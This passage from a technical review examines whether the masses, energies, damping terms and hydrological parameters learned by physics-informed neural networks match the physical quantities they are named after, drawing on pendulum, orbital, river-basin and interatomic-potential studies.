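If the pendulum swings freely, τ = 0 and the mass cancels, leaving θ̈ = −(g/l) sin θ. We can therefore recover only the ratio g/l from a recording of the angle. A 1-metre pendulum on Earth swings just like a 16.5-centimetre one on the Moon, and a 1-kilogram weight swings just like a 2-kilogram one.

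| Rod of 1 metre on Earth | 1 kg | 2 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration when released from horizontal | 9.81 rad/s² | 9.81 rad/s² |
| Potential energy at horizontal, measured from the bottom | 9.81 J | 19.62 J |
| Torque that holds it horizontal | 9.81 N m | 19.62 N m |
| Initial acceleration when 1 N m acts on it at the bottom | 1 rad/s² | 0.5 rad/s² |

A network trained only on free swings may therefore learn the values in either column, or those for any other mass, and predict the motion equally well. An engineer who reads "19.62 joules" from it learns nothing about the weight. A single torque measurement is enough to distinguish the two pendulums.

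Friction adds a third quantity with the same unknown scale. With a damping torque dθ̇ in the equation, free motion determines only the ratio d/(ml²), so damping of 0.3 on the lighter pendulum produces the same motion as 0.6 on the heavier one. If the modeller knows the inertia, the gravity torque or the damping in absolute units, the other two can be calculated from the motion.

### Accurate trajectories with the wrong parts

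Bhardwaj and Bajaj (2026), in *PHAST*, give a network all three of these quantities. They extend Hamilton's equations with a damping matrix D:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p, dp/dt = −∂H/∂q − D(q) ∂H/∂p

The structure prevents D from adding energy, so H can only fall or stay constant, apart from errors due to the finite time step. The model observes only positions and estimates velocities from them. Its designers can supply the inertia and the potential so that it learns only the damping, or they can supply some or none of this and have it learn the rest.

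They examined what the data determine with a frictionless double pendulum, two weights on two rods. Training drove the sum of inertial, Coriolis and gravity torques towards zero, as it should be when nobody pushes. These are the errors for the version with the most general inertia matrix, averaged over two training runs:

| What the model was given | Error in inertia | Error in gravity torque |
|---|---|---|
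| The true potential | 0.011 | – |
| The true inertia | – | 0.094 |
| The formula of the potential, without its two coefficients | 0.035 | 0.082 |
| Neither | 2.37 | 6.93 |

The last row shows a complete failure. The true inertia matrix has 2 and 1 on its diagonal and the cosine of an angle off it, so its size on the same measure is between 2.2 and 2.6, and a model with zero inertia would score about as badly as the learned one. The learned model may be close to that, because setting both the inertia and the gravity torque to zero makes their sum exactly zero for any motion (the case α = 0). Bhardwaj and Bajaj write that the trajectory error stayed low, although their table lists only the errors in the inertia and the gravity torque. A low trajectory error is plausible, since shrinking both by the same factor leaves every acceleration unchanged.

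The formula alone can't explain the apparent remedy in the third row, because doubling the inertia and both coefficients would still make the torques add up to zero. These data therefore can't determine the scale, which must have come from something else, such as the values from which training started.

Damping caused similar trouble in a pendulum with air drag, where the true damping varies between 0.3 and 0.8 depending on the angle. Bhardwaj and Bajaj scored the model's recovery of this curve with R², where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than predicting the average. When the inertia and potential were supplied, the model recovered the curve well from position data alone, with an R² of 0.996.

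When the physics was only partly known, the model with the most accurate forecasts recovered the damping least accurately. With an unrestricted damping term, the forecast error over 100 steps was 0.059, but the R² for the damping was −90. The learned damping was off by 1.33 on average, more than the largest true value. Capping the variable part of the damping at 0.5 raised the R² to 0.70 and increased the forecast error only slightly, to 0.071. Here too, the unrestricted term had been compensating for errors in the rest of the model.

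The cap helped because it matched the range of the true damping, which varies by exactly 0.5. In a shorter series of training runs, a cap of 0.5 gave an R² of 0.47, while caps of 0.25 and 1.0 gave −0.08 and −1.5. The forecast errors for the three caps were 0.180, 0.175 and 0.175, so nobody could have chosen the right cap from the forecasts. An engineer would need to know roughly how large the damping should be, from an independent measurement or from experience with similar machines.

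### A black hole with a strange Lagrangian

Restricting L to a simple form at least limits the number of wrong answers. Caglar, Kalabalik and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Schwarzschild Geodesic Motion with Lagrangian Neural Networks*, show what a single unrestricted network does. They trained it on the motion of bodies falling freely around a black hole that doesn't rotate. The inputs are time t, distance r, angle φ and the rates at which these change by the falling body's own clock. General relativity gives the Lagrangian, in units where the speed of light is 1:

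L = ½ [ −(1 − rₛ/r) ṫ² + ṙ²/(1 − rₛ/r) + r² φ̇² ]

where rₛ is the radius of the black hole. There is no potential energy, because the effect of gravity lies entirely in the three coefficients. These coefficients are the geometry of space and time around the black hole, and they form the diagonal of the model's inertia matrix. Reading that matrix from a trained network would amount to measuring the geometry from orbits.

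The network predicted eight test orbits well. It reproduced the slow turning of the ellipses and the slowing of time, and it kept energy and angular momentum constant to within a few percent. Its accelerations also had nearly the right shape across the training range.

The learned Lagrangian differed from the true one. When all velocities are zero, the true Lagrangian is zero everywhere, but the learned one varied strongly with distance and slightly with angle, as though it contained a potential. Its inertia matrix also had off-diagonal entries linking time with angle and distance with angle. A link between time and angle is a sign of a rotating black hole, so someone who took the matrix at face value could conclude that this black hole rotates.

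Caglar and colleagues point out that if the Lagrangian contained only terms quadratic in the velocities, the orbits would determine the geometry up to a constant factor. But their network started from simple quadratic terms and could add any function to them, so it could learn any of the many Lagrangians that produce the same accelerations.

The way Caglar and colleagues scaled their data also made L harder to interpret. Distances in the training set are in the hundreds and angular velocities in the thousandths, and training failed with the earlier scaling method, which used the same factor for a coordinate and its velocity. They therefore scaled positions and velocities by independent factors. The network then learned well, but its output is no longer the physical Lagrangian in different units, because a scaled velocity is no longer the rate of change of the matching scaled position. After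 they converted the inertia matrix back to physical units, it still differed from the true one.

### Forces between particles

Interactions between several bodies can also give a network's inner quantities a definite meaning. A graph network represents each body as a node. One small network computes a list of numbers, called a message, for every pair of bodies, and a second network turns the sum of a body's incoming messages into its acceleration.

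In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) asked when such messages are forces. Suppose two neighbours exert forces F₁ and F₂. Both the forces and the messages add up, so the second network must turn the sum of the two messages into the sum of the two forces. A continuous function with this property is linear. If a message has as many components as the force, it must be the force, apart from a linear mixing of the components. In two dimensions, for example, a message could hold 3Fₓ + F_y and Fₓ − F_y.

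Cranmer and colleagues trained graph networks on simulated particles with known force laws. When they limited the length of the messages passed between particles, or penalized the use of many components, the messages closely matched mixtures of the true force's components in most of the systems. Messages in ordinary graph networks, which had many more components than the force, did not. They then used symbolic regression, a search through short formulas for one that fits given numbers, to translate the messages into the known laws.

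### Newton's law from thirty years of orbits

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, applied this method to the solar system. They used NASA's record of the positions and velocities of 31 bodies, the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, at intervals of half an hour. Thirty years served for training and the next three for testing. The network computes a vector for each pair of bodies, adds up the vectors acting on a body, and divides the sum by one trainable number that belongs to that body:

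acceleration of body i = (sum of the vectors acting on i) / vᵢ

Nobody gave the network any masses. After training, the numbers vᵢ matched the true masses with an average error of about 9.1%. Symbolic regression, applied to 500 examples of the learned vectors, tested over a hundred million formulas. The one with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity was

F = −G M₁ M₂ **r** / r³,

which is Newton's law of gravitation, with **r** the displacement between the two bodies. The team then replaced the network with this formula and fitted the masses and G again. The average error in the masses fell to about 1.6%, and predictions for the three test years were as good as those of Newton's law with the correct masses.

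Much of this result was built in before training. Lemos and colleagues imposed Newton's second law by dividing the summed forces by vᵢ, and his third law by making the two vectors between a pair of bodies equal and opposite. The third law makes vᵢ a mass. The Moon accelerates towards the Earth about 81 times as strongly as the Earth does towards the Moon, so if the two forces are equal, the Moon's mass must be about 1/81 of the Earth's. If the network could set each force separately, it could double both vᵢ for the Moon and the forces on it, and still predict the same orbit. Dividing the summed forces by a single number, instead of passing them to a second network as earlier graph networks did, also removed the linear mixing of force components.

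Doubling every force and every vᵢ leaves the accelerations unchanged, so Lemos and colleagues fixed the scale by setting the Sun's vᵢ to 1. The masses they recovered are therefore fractions of the Sun's mass, and no recording of these orbits could convert them to kilograms. This undetermined scale is the factor α again. Free motion was enough to determine the mass ratios because the bodies pull on each other. These pulls play the same role as the applied torque in a robot arm, and a lone pendulum lacks them.

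Symbolic regression improved on the network in a way that more training had not. The network's orbits began to drift from the true ones after several months, and its masses were only roughly right, since a flexible force function can absorb part of an error in a mass. Replacing that function with the formula left little to adjust except the masses and G. The search was also well suited to finding Newton's law, which is a short formula. It used only the four basic arithmetic operations, received the distance between the bodies as an input, and preferred short formulas. A force law without a short formula would have been much harder to find. When the true law is unknown, Lemos and colleagues recommend treating the formulas as candidates for further experiments.

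Some masses stayed wrong even with the right formula. A body's own mass cancels from its acceleration under gravity, so its mass can be inferred only from its pull on other bodies. Small moons such as Phoebe and Nereid barely affect other bodies, and their masses were among the least accurate. So were the masses of bodies without a moon in the data, such as Venus. Lemos and colleagues measured the correlation between a body's gravitational influence and the error in its mass, both on logarithmic scales, and found −0.64 before the second fit and −0.87 after it. Most of the error that remained once the flexible network was removed came from the limits of the orbital data.

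### Where the accuracy comes from

Networks built on mechanics often predict better than ordinary ones, but this does not by itself show that they have found the right energies. In *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) tested the usual explanation, energy conservation, by relaxing the built-in features of these networks. They found that the advantage came instead from modelling acceleration directly, with velocity setting how position changes, and from avoiding needless complexity caused by the choice of coordinates. Networks with just these features matched or beat the Hamiltonian ones on systems that conserve energy, and did much better on systems that don't.

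A network that predicts acceleration directly contains no mass or energy. It could describe the pendulum perfectly with θ̈ = −9.81 sin θ, and readers would have no learned mass or energy to mistake for the true one. If it forecasts as well as a Hamiltonian network, the Hamiltonian network's forecasts are not evidence that its learned function H is the true energy.

PHAST forecast the motion of a pendulum with air drag better than the sequence models Bhardwaj and Bajaj compared it with, but it did not recover the true damping. With inertia, potential and damping all left free, its forecast error was 0.298, against 0.435 for the best sequence model, and its damping had an R² of −97. The sequence models predicted the next position from earlier ones and had no built-in relation between position, velocity and acceleration, so the comparison can't show how much of PHAST's advantage came from modelling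 energies and how much came from that relation.

Lutter and Peters made a fairer comparison, because their ordinary network also predicted acceleration. With 100,000 training samples, it followed the simulated pendulum for 2.5 seconds before its error passed roughly 5 degrees. The Lagrangian network with separate M and V stayed within that limit for 5.6 seconds. Here the energies did seem to help, although the Lagrangian network also had the advantage of training the same weights on both torques and accelerations, while the ordinary approach used a separate network for each.

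## Do parameters learned inside a river model mean what their names say?

An engineer can check the mass that a network has learned for a pendulum by pushing the pendulum, but hydrologists can't run a similar experiment on a river basin. Gauges record the rain that falls and the water that leaves, but nobody can directly measure all the water held in a basin's soil and rock. Hydrologists therefore want models that calculate these stores, and they have tested whether the learned values mean what their names suggest more directly than researchers in other fields have.

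### How a network supplies the parameters

In HBV, the bucket model that Feng and colleagues joined to an LSTM, rain and meltwater reach the soil first. Part of this water stays there, and the rest moves on towards groundwater and the river. The share that moves on depends on how full the soil is:

share = (soil water / capacity)^β

If the soil's capacity is 200 mm and β is 2, 25% of the rain moves on when the soil holds 100 mm of water, and 56% moves on when it holds 150 mm. Other parameters control evaporation, snowmelt, seepage into deeper stores and how fast each store empties into the river.

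In an ordinary bucket model, a program fits the parameters to one basin's flow record. In the hybrid, the LSTM supplies them, and the designer decides whether a parameter keeps one value for the whole record or gets a new value every day.

That choice affects whether the parameters can have a definite meaning. A soil with a capacity of 400 mm and a β of 1 also passes on a quarter of the rain when it holds 100 mm. At 150 mm, however, it passes on 38%, while the other soil passes on 56%. If the parameters are fixed, one pair of values has to fit both days, so the flow record can help to tell the two soils apart. If both parameters can change every day, many different pairs will fit each day.

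Hydrologists usually score the predicted river flow with the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE):

NSE = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences between the observed flow and its average)

If a river carries 1, 2 and 6 mm on three days, its average is 3 mm, and the squared differences from the average add up to 14. Predictions of 1, 3 and 5 mm have squared errors that add up to 2, so the NSE is 1 − 2/14, or 0.86. Most studies report the median NSE over all their basins, calculated for years they did not use in training.

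### Evaporation and groundwater flow that nobody trained on

The favourable evidence comes from the American study by Feng and colleagues, which covered 671 basins. An LSTM without any bucket model reached a median NSE of 0.72. Their hybrid reached 0.715 when two of its parameters, β and γ, changed daily, and 0.694 when all parameters were fixed. The parameter γ is an exponent they had added to the formula for evapotranspiration. The original HBV, also with parameters from a network, reached 0.628.

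They then compared two variables the hybrid was not trained on with outside estimates. In the median basin, its eight-day evapotranspiration totals correlated at 0.85 with those from a NASA product that calculates evapotranspiration from weather data and satellite observations of plants. Across the basins, its baseflow index, the share of river flow that comes slowly out of groundwater, correlated at 0.745 with published values.

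The agreement on groundwater is not fully independent, because the published shares come from a numerical filter that separates slow from fast changes in the river-flow record, and the hybrid was trained to reproduce river flow in the same basins. Feng and colleagues call the match unsurprising and warn that neither comparison uses ground truth. The NASA product has large errors of its own. An earlier comparison found that it differed from measuring stations by 26 to 32 mm a month.

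Models that predicted flow better didn't reliably estimate internal quantities better either. The original HBV predicted the river much less well than the hybrid with fixed parameters, but evapotranspiration from both models had a correlation of 0.79 with satellite estimates. This is probably partly because evapotranspiration follows the seasons, as can any model that receives the temperature. When Feng and colleagues let only β change daily, the NSE for flow rose from 0.694 to 0.711, but the correlation for the groundwater share fell from 0.729 to 0.692.

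The named parameters were more useful for diagnosis. Letting γ change daily raised the correlation for evapotranspiration from 0.79 to 0.83, while letting β change had no effect. Feng and colleagues concluded that the fault lay in HBV's treatment of evapotranspiration, either because the model estimates the atmosphere's demand for water too crudely or because it contains no vegetation. An LSTM alone has no evapotranspiration formula to which anyone could trace a fault in this way.

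The daily values of β also varied with the season. They peaked in October and were lowest in March or April, so the model turned more of the rain into runoff in late winter. Feng and colleagues suggest that β was compensating for a process missing from HBV. In a real basin, months of accumulated groundwater make the river respond more strongly to rain, but in HBV the deep store has no influence on how much rain runs off. If they are right, the changing β reflects something real about the basin, but not the fixed relation between soil wetness and runoff that it is defined to describe.

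They warned against giving daily values to more parameters. Some, such as the rate at which groundwater drains, should not change from day to day. Because an LSTM is so flexible, a model with daily values for every parameter could predict well but become a variant of an LSTM with no physical significance.

### A deliberately implausible model

Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2024), in *To bucket or not to bucket?*, tested that warning on 669 river basins in Great Britain. Their LSTM received rain, temperature, potential evapotranspiration (the amount the air could take up if water were plentiful) and 22 attributes of each basin. Every day, the LSTM supplied new values for all the parameters of a bucket model. They trained on data from 1980 to 1997 and tested on data from 1998 to 2008.

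They used the same LSTM with three bucket models. The realistic one, a close relative of HBV, has eight parameters and stores for snow, soil water, fast flow, interflow (water that moves sideways below the surface) and groundwater. The simplest has one bucket and two parameters, the emptying time k and a factor that scales evapotranspiration. The third, which they named NonSense, sends all water through the groundwater store, then the interflow store, and finally the soil, which is roughly the reverse of the route real rain takes.

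| Model | Median NSE, bucket model alone | Median NSE, parameters from the LSTM | Soil moisture correlation, parameters from the LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic model | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| One bucket | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| NonSense | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| LSTM without a bucket model | – | 0.87 | – |

When the bucket models ran alone with fixed parameters, the more realistic ones scored higher. The realistic model was far ahead, and NonSense, the model with the impossible route, came last. When the LSTM supplied the parameters, the single-bucket model did slightly better than the realistic one. Even the NonSense hybrid beat the stand-alone realistic model in 60% of the basins.

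Acuña Espinoza and colleagues let the LSTM set k, a store's emptying time, anywhere from 1 to 500 days, so a store that holds 100 mm can release anything from 0.2 to 100 mm in a day. In the NonSense hybrid, training pushed the emptying times of the first two stores down to the lowest values allowed, so water passed quickly through the stores that should not have come first. The researchers suspect that a wider range would have improved the hybrid's score further.

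Dams and water withdrawals don't explain the result. In a subset of 60 basins with little human influence, the LSTM alone scored 0.88, the realistic hybrid 0.87, the one-bucket hybrid 0.88 and the NonSense hybrid 0.82. The realistic bucket model alone stayed at 0.76.

Hydrologists often treat bucket models as competing hypotheses about a basin and prefer the one that predicts best. The British experiment shows that this doesn't work when an LSTM sets all the parameters daily, because the LSTM compensates for errors in the model's structure. An anonymous referee of the paper proposed a more extreme model, in which river flow is just rain times a factor c that the LSTM sets each day. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues replied that this would very likely predict as well as an LSTM, but that nobody would learn anything about the basin from c. They similarly described the one-bucket hybrid as a variant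 of an LSTM.

Acuña Espinoza and colleagues also looked at how the parameters changed over time in two basins. In one, the soil capacity and β rose in dry periods and fell in wet ones, which sent less water towards the river when flows were low. The simpler explanation is that the LSTM can affect the river only through the parameters, so it raised the capacity to hold water back, although vegetation or root depth might also change a soil's usable capacity a little over the year. In the other basin, most parameters fluctuated rapidly. The hybrid improved most on the stand-alone model there, with an NSE of 0.90 against 0.73. They argue that a perfect bucket model would need only constant parameters, and that the fluctuations are the LSTM's corrections for processes the bucket model lacks.

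### Why the soil moisture match proves little

Acuña Espinoza and colleagues also compared the water in the model's soil store with soil moisture from ERA5-Land, a global reconstruction of past conditions on land. For the realistic hybrid, the median correlation across basins was 0.86, although it had not been trained on soil moisture data. They took this as a sign that a well-structured bucket model keeps some of its interpretability.

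The other correlations weaken this conclusion considerably. NonSense, whose stores are in an impossible order, reached 0.85, and the single bucket, which doesn't separate soil water from groundwater, reached 0.82. The realistic bucket model without any LSTM also reached 0.86. The test therefore barely distinguished good structures from bad ones.

Acuña Espinoza and colleagues explain that the models agree because they all receive the same rain and potential evapotranspiration. Soil gets wetter when it rains and dries as it loses water to the air, so almost any store that fills and empties with the weather will roughly track real soil moisture.

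Correlation is also a lenient measure for anything seasonal, as the anonymous referee pointed out. If a shared yearly cycle accounts for 85% of the variation in each of two records, they correlate at 0.85 even when the rest of their variation is unrelated. Correlation also ignores scale, so a store that always held three times too much water could still match perfectly. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues answered that they had rescaled the records to run from 0 to 1 because they wanted to compare only the timing of the changes. That is a reasonable aim, but the comparison does not test whether the model holds the right amount of water.

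ERA5-Land is itself the output of a model, so the comparison shows only that two models agree. ERA5-Land covers four depths, and the team reported the comparison with the 28 to 100 cm layer, which gave the highest correlation for every model.

Grey Nearing, a hydrologist at Google Research, refereed the paper and suggested that the bucket model might be "simply doing nothing" while the LSTM provided all the information about soil moisture. In their published reply, *Response to RC2* (2023), Acuña Espinoza and colleagues accepted that the bucket model had not improved the flow predictions, but maintained that it still gave access to soil moisture without further training. Nearing's suspicion can't be quite right for the final results, because the bucket model matched ERA5-Land just as well using weather data without an LSTM. But his broader complaint holds, because the match does not show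 that the LSTM and the bucket model together learned anything about soil. Probes can also read soil moisture from a plain LSTM, and they reached a correlation of 0.90 in the same basins.

Another result gives the hybrid limited support. The realistic hybrid's soil store correlated at 0.96 with that of the same bucket model run alone, so the LSTM's daily changes to the parameters hadn't disturbed the soil store much, although they could have. A hydrologist who already trusts the stand-alone model's soil moisture can trust the hybrid's about as much.

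### Fixed parameters and meaningless inputs

If parameters that change daily hide faults in a model's structure, the obvious remedy is to keep the parameters fixed. In *An argument for parsimony in differentiable hydrologic models*, Poudel and Steinschneider (2026) tested how much accuracy this loses, using HBV with 20 parameters and 531 basins in the United States. They kept a fifth of the basins out of training to test the models on new rivers.

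One version used a plain network without memory to turn 30 attributes of a basin into one set of parameters. The other used an LSTM that also took a year of weather data as input. The LSTM produced a new set of parameters for each stretch of the record during training, but only one set per basin in testing. Many earlier studies call this arrangement "static", although the parameters vary during training. Poudel and Steinschneider ran each version with one copy of HBV and with sixteen copies, each with its own parameters, and averaged the sixteen predicted flows.

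With one copy, the LSTM had a median NSE of 0.67 and the plain network 0.63. With sixteen copies, both scored 0.71 in years outside the training period, and in unseen basins the plain network scored 0.63 and the LSTM 0.62. Fixed parameters therefore did not reduce accuracy when the model had sixteen sets of them.

That condition weakens the case for interpreting the parameters physically. Sixteen copies of HBV have 320 parameters per basin, and training fits only the average of the sixteen flows, so one copy can have an unrealistic soil capacity if the other fifteen offset it. The version a hydrologist could interpret, a single copy with fixed parameters, scored 0.08 lower. Poudel and Steinschneider acknowledge that averaging reduces transparency. They claim that fixed parameters are easier to examine with the usual tools, not that they are more realistic.

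Poudel and Steinschneider next checked whether the networks use the basin's attributes in a physically sensible way. Hydrologists include soil, geology, climate and land cover because these should determine the parameters. Clay soil, for example, should make a basin respond quickly to rain. They retrained the sixteen-copy models twice, once giving the networks only each basin's latitude and longitude, and once after shuffling the complete lists of attributes among the basins, so that a desert basin might get the soils and climate of a mountain basin.

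| Description of the basin | Known basins, other years: plain network | Known basins, other years: LSTM | Unseen basins: plain network | Unseen basins: LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True attributes | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Latitude and longitude only | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Shuffled attributes | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

In basins used in training, the wrong soils and climates worked almost as well as the right ones. Poudel and Steinschneider think the networks use the attributes there as identifiers. Thirty numbers, true or false, are enough to recognise a basin, and training can then attach suitable parameters to it. Two coordinates seem harder to use this way. In unseen basins, coordinates worked as well as the full list of attributes, probably because neighbouring basins behave alike and the network can give a new basin parameters similar to those of its neighbours.

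A parameter could still have the right value in a basin used in training, since training fitted it to that basin's river. But the experiment undermines the explanation for that value. A hydrologist who sees the network assign a large soil capacity to a basin with deep soil can't conclude that it has learned how soil depth affects capacity, because it might instead have learned where the basin is. This matters most when someone uses the model to predict the effects of a change in land cover, or applies it on another continent. Poudel and Steinschneider caution that equal scores don't prove that the network trained on true attributes ignores their physical content.

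Poudel and Steinschneider also examined whether the LSTM's parameters varied over time for good reason. In most basins they hardly changed. In a few, the soil capacity, a factor on potential evapotranspiration and a seepage rate rose and fell together with the seasons, a pattern that looks physical. But letting the parameters change during testing, every 60 days or every day, gave no better predictions than one fixed set, even in the 20 basins where the parameters varied most. They suggest that the cycles come from equifinality, with the model drifting between sets of parameters that fit equally well.

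Poudel and Steinschneider didn't test models trained to output a new value at every step, so this finding doesn't extend to the daily β of Feng and colleagues. In Feng and colleagues' model, the varying parameters did improve the predictions, though only by about 0.02.

### What the proponents reply

Feng and colleagues can fairly object that the British experiment tested a design they had advised against. They let at most two parameters change daily and kept the rest fixed, while Acuña Espinoza and colleagues let all of them change. Two daily parameters leave less room than eight to compensate for errors in the model's structure. How much less is unclear, but running a deliberately broken structure with only one or two daily parameters would show it.

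In workshop slides, Chaopeng Shen, whose group developed the method, describes the physical equations as prior knowledge that keeps the learning within "an interpretable scope" (Shen, 2025). Shen also reports better results for variables the model wasn't trained on than traditional calibration of bucket models gives. That comparison doesn't show whether the bucket structure adds anything to an LSTM, which is what Nearing had asked.

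In *Physics-Informed, Differentiable Hydrologic Models for Capturing Unseen Extreme Events* (2026), Shen's group reports that letting more parameters vary daily improved predictions of extreme flows and had only a minimal influence on the variables the model was not trained on. The structure may protect soil moisture and evapotranspiration from the LSTM's adjustments, or the weather may determine them so strongly that hardly any choice of parameters would change them, as the British correlations suggest. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing the variables with measurements that a model with a broken structure fails to match.

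Extreme floods offer indirect evidence about the structure. If the bucket model contributed nothing, a hybrid should do as badly as an LSTM on floods larger than any in its training data. The 2026 paper finds that the hybrid underestimates peaks less, and suggests that the water balance and the simple rules for emptying the stores are the reason. In *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model* (2025), Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues had found the two kinds of model about equally good on such floods. Shen objected that they had trained their hybrid with different software, built around an LSTM that predicts one day at a time. In *Response to CC1* (2024), Acuña Espinoza and colleagues defended their implementation as appropriate and correct. If the hybrid's advantage depends on the training software, it is weak evidence that the structure is physically right,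 but if it proves robust, it will be the best evidence that the equations contribute something of their own.

### When the rainfall record is wrong

The water balance is the one part of the structure that an LSTM can't override, and it can make predictions worse. In the British study, the LSTM alone had an NSE below zero in 3 of the 669 basins, while the realistic hybrid's was below zero in 44. Most of those 44 were also among the worst basins for the stand-alone bucket model. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues suspect that errors in the weather data are the cause.

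Suppose the gauges in a basin record 800 mm of rain a year, but the river carries 850 mm because much of the rain falls on hills without gauges. A model that conserves water will underestimate the river's flow by at least 50 mm every year, even if it sets evapotranspiration to zero. An LSTM can learn that this river carries more water than the recorded rain would supply.

*Role of the water balance constraint in the long short-term memory network* describes the field as having no consensus on whether to give up strict conservation. *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process* (Frame, Kratzert and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea that errors in the data explain why LSTMs predict better than bucket models. It used two rainfall records for the same basins with different long-term totals, so at least one must be wrong. Nearing, a co-author, cites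 the paper as a demonstration that LSTMs can correct for such biases. But this ability seems to account for only a small part of LSTMs' advantage, according to Xia's summary of the evidence in *From hydrological laws to catchment models* (2026). Xia also notes that the mass-conserving LSTM of Hoedt and colleagues came within 0.02 of an ordinary LSTM's median NSE.

For interpretation, the more serious problem is where the error goes when a model conserves water and still fits the river. *A Deep Learning Architecture for Conservative Dynamical Systems* describes how to loosen the constraint when nobody has measured evapotranspiration or the seepage into deep rock. The model gets an extra outlet that doesn't count towards the river flow, and it learns how much water to send there. The water in that outlet is the net total of everything unmeasured:

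extra outlet = evapotranspiration + deep seepage − rain that the gauges missed

Labelling it "evapotranspiration" would be a mistake wherever water seeps away or the gauges miss rain.

Strict conservation does help with validation, as the low scores in the 44 basins illustrate. When a model that can't create water fails badly, a hydrologist has reason to check the rain gauges. The LSTM predicted well in those basins, so its scores gave no reason to check them.

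### Adding structure instead of flexibility

Some hydrologists have tried to do without the LSTM altogether, which removes the main source of compensation. Farmani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Aware AI for Rainfall–Runoff Modeling*, use the mass-conserving perceptron, a single store whose outflow and losses are learned fractions of its content. In the basic version, the fraction that leaves as river flow is

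fraction = σ(a × storage + b),

where σ is a curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1, and a and b are numbers set by training. The fraction changes only when the storage changes. Anyone can plot it as a curve and see how the basin releases water when it is dry and when it is wet. An LSTM that sets the fraction each day leaves no such curve to inspect.

They added physics to this store in steps and tested each version on 15 American basins in different climates. The simplest version was a soil bucket with a maximum content and a constant emptying rate. They then made the emptying rate depend on wetness, added pore space, limited how fast rain can soak in, and added a water table. They scored the predictions with a relative of the NSE that combines timing, average flow and variability, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average flow. The median score rose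 from 0.62 for the simplest version to 0.77 for the fullest, and most of the rise came from making the emptying rate depend on wetness. An LSTM trained separately on each basin reached 0.80.

Unlike in the British hybrids, a missing process lowered the score. The models had no store for snow, and in one snowy basin the best of them scored 0.29 while the LSTM scored 0.69. A hydrologist who sees this failure knows to add a snow store. When an LSTM supplies the parameters, it can imitate the missing store and keep the score high.

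Adding physics didn't help everywhere. When Farmani and colleagues let water drain out of the bottom of the soil and leave the model, the simplest version's flow score rose from 0.62 to 0.73, mainly because of gains in dry and snowy basins. In rainy regions, drainage made the predictions worse. They read this as evidence about which processes matter in which climate, and it may be. But the drain is also an extra outlet of the kind described above. In a dry basin it could be removing water that really evaporated, or rain that is in the input data but never fell, so a better flow score can't confirm that the water reaches deep rock.

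Farmani and colleagues also picked the best of their 20 versions for each basin. The selected versions had a median of 0.81 and beat the LSTM in 7 of 15 basins. This comparison favors the physical models because the LSTM had no such choice of structures.

The physical names also make the number of stores a basin needs seem clearer than it is. *A Gated Catchment Hydrology Model (GCHM) for Physically-Interpretable Rainfall-Evapotranspiration-Runoff Simulation* (2026) concludes from 50 basins that a model for all climates needs at least five. *Effective catchment hydrologic representations are low-dimensional but interaction-dependent* (Wang, 2026) finds that models with two stores do better than models with up to five when the stores can share information about their contents. The number therefore depends on what the designer allows each store to do, and good predictions from a five-store model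 don't show that the basin contains five separate bodies of water.

Xia's model has the strongest result among those without a daily network. Xia started from a simple model with 11 parameters per basin, looked for systematic errors, and added a process from the hydrological literature to correct each one, keeping the addition if it improved predictions on data reserved for development. AI agents helped with the search. The final model has 14 internal variables and 35 fixed parameters per basin. Its median NSE was 0.863 on 602 British basins and 0.765 on 593 American ones, compared with 0.869 and 0.751 for an LSTM trained on the same inputs. It scored 0.778 on 505 Australian basins not used to develop it, where the LSTM scored 0.762. Averages of several LSTMs still score slightly higher.

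This partly confirms the suspicion Feng and colleagues had when β changed with the seasons, that HBV lacks some memory of past weather. Many of Xia's additions are variables that contain no water but change how the stores release it. Once those were in the equations, the parameters no longer had to vary to make up for their absence.

Xia's parameters stay constant and sit in equations that a hydrologist can read, so no network can compensate for errors from day to day, but the 35 parameters can still compensate for one another. Many combinations of soil capacity, seepage and evaporation could match the river's flow very well, as Beven argued about much simpler models. Measurements of soil moisture, snow or evaporation in the same basins would narrow the choice, provided they are used to check amounts as well as timing.

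## What do the energies, forces and charges inside models of molecules show?

A quantum-mechanical calculation gives the energy of any arrangement of a molecule's atoms and the force on each atom. These calculations are slow. With the usual method, density functional theory, computing time rises about eightfold when the number of electrons doubles. Chemists therefore train neural networks, called machine-learned interatomic potentials, on the results and use the networks instead.

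Most of these models compute the total energy of N atoms as a sum:

E = e₁ + e₂ + … + e_N

Each term comes from a network whose input describes the surroundings of one atom, typically its neighbours within 5 or 6 ångströms. An ångström (Å) is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the length of a chemical bond. *Introduction to machine learning potentials for atomistic simulations* (2024) describes a common design with one small network for each element. Atoms of the same element share a network, so swapping two of them leaves the energy unchanged, and a model trained on small systems can also be applied to large ones.

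Differentiating this energy gives the forces, as in a Hamiltonian network, so they conserve energy whatever the weights are. If moving two atoms 0.01 Å further apart lowers the energy by 0.02 electronvolts (eV), they repel each other with a force of 2 eV/Å. Designers usually build in rotational symmetry too, either by giving the network only distances and angles or by using layers whose internal vectors rotate with the molecule.

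The design therefore guarantees that the model obeys two laws. It also includes named internal quantities, which are the energies of single atoms and, in some models, their electric charges.

### Forces with and without an energy

Some recent models predict forces directly with a separate output instead of differentiating the energy, so the forces are no longer guaranteed to be consistent with the energy. Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2024) estimate in *The dark side of the forces* that differentiation multiplies the computation needed to run a model by two to three and to train it by about three. Avoiding it is attractive because a simulation may need the forces at millions of time steps.

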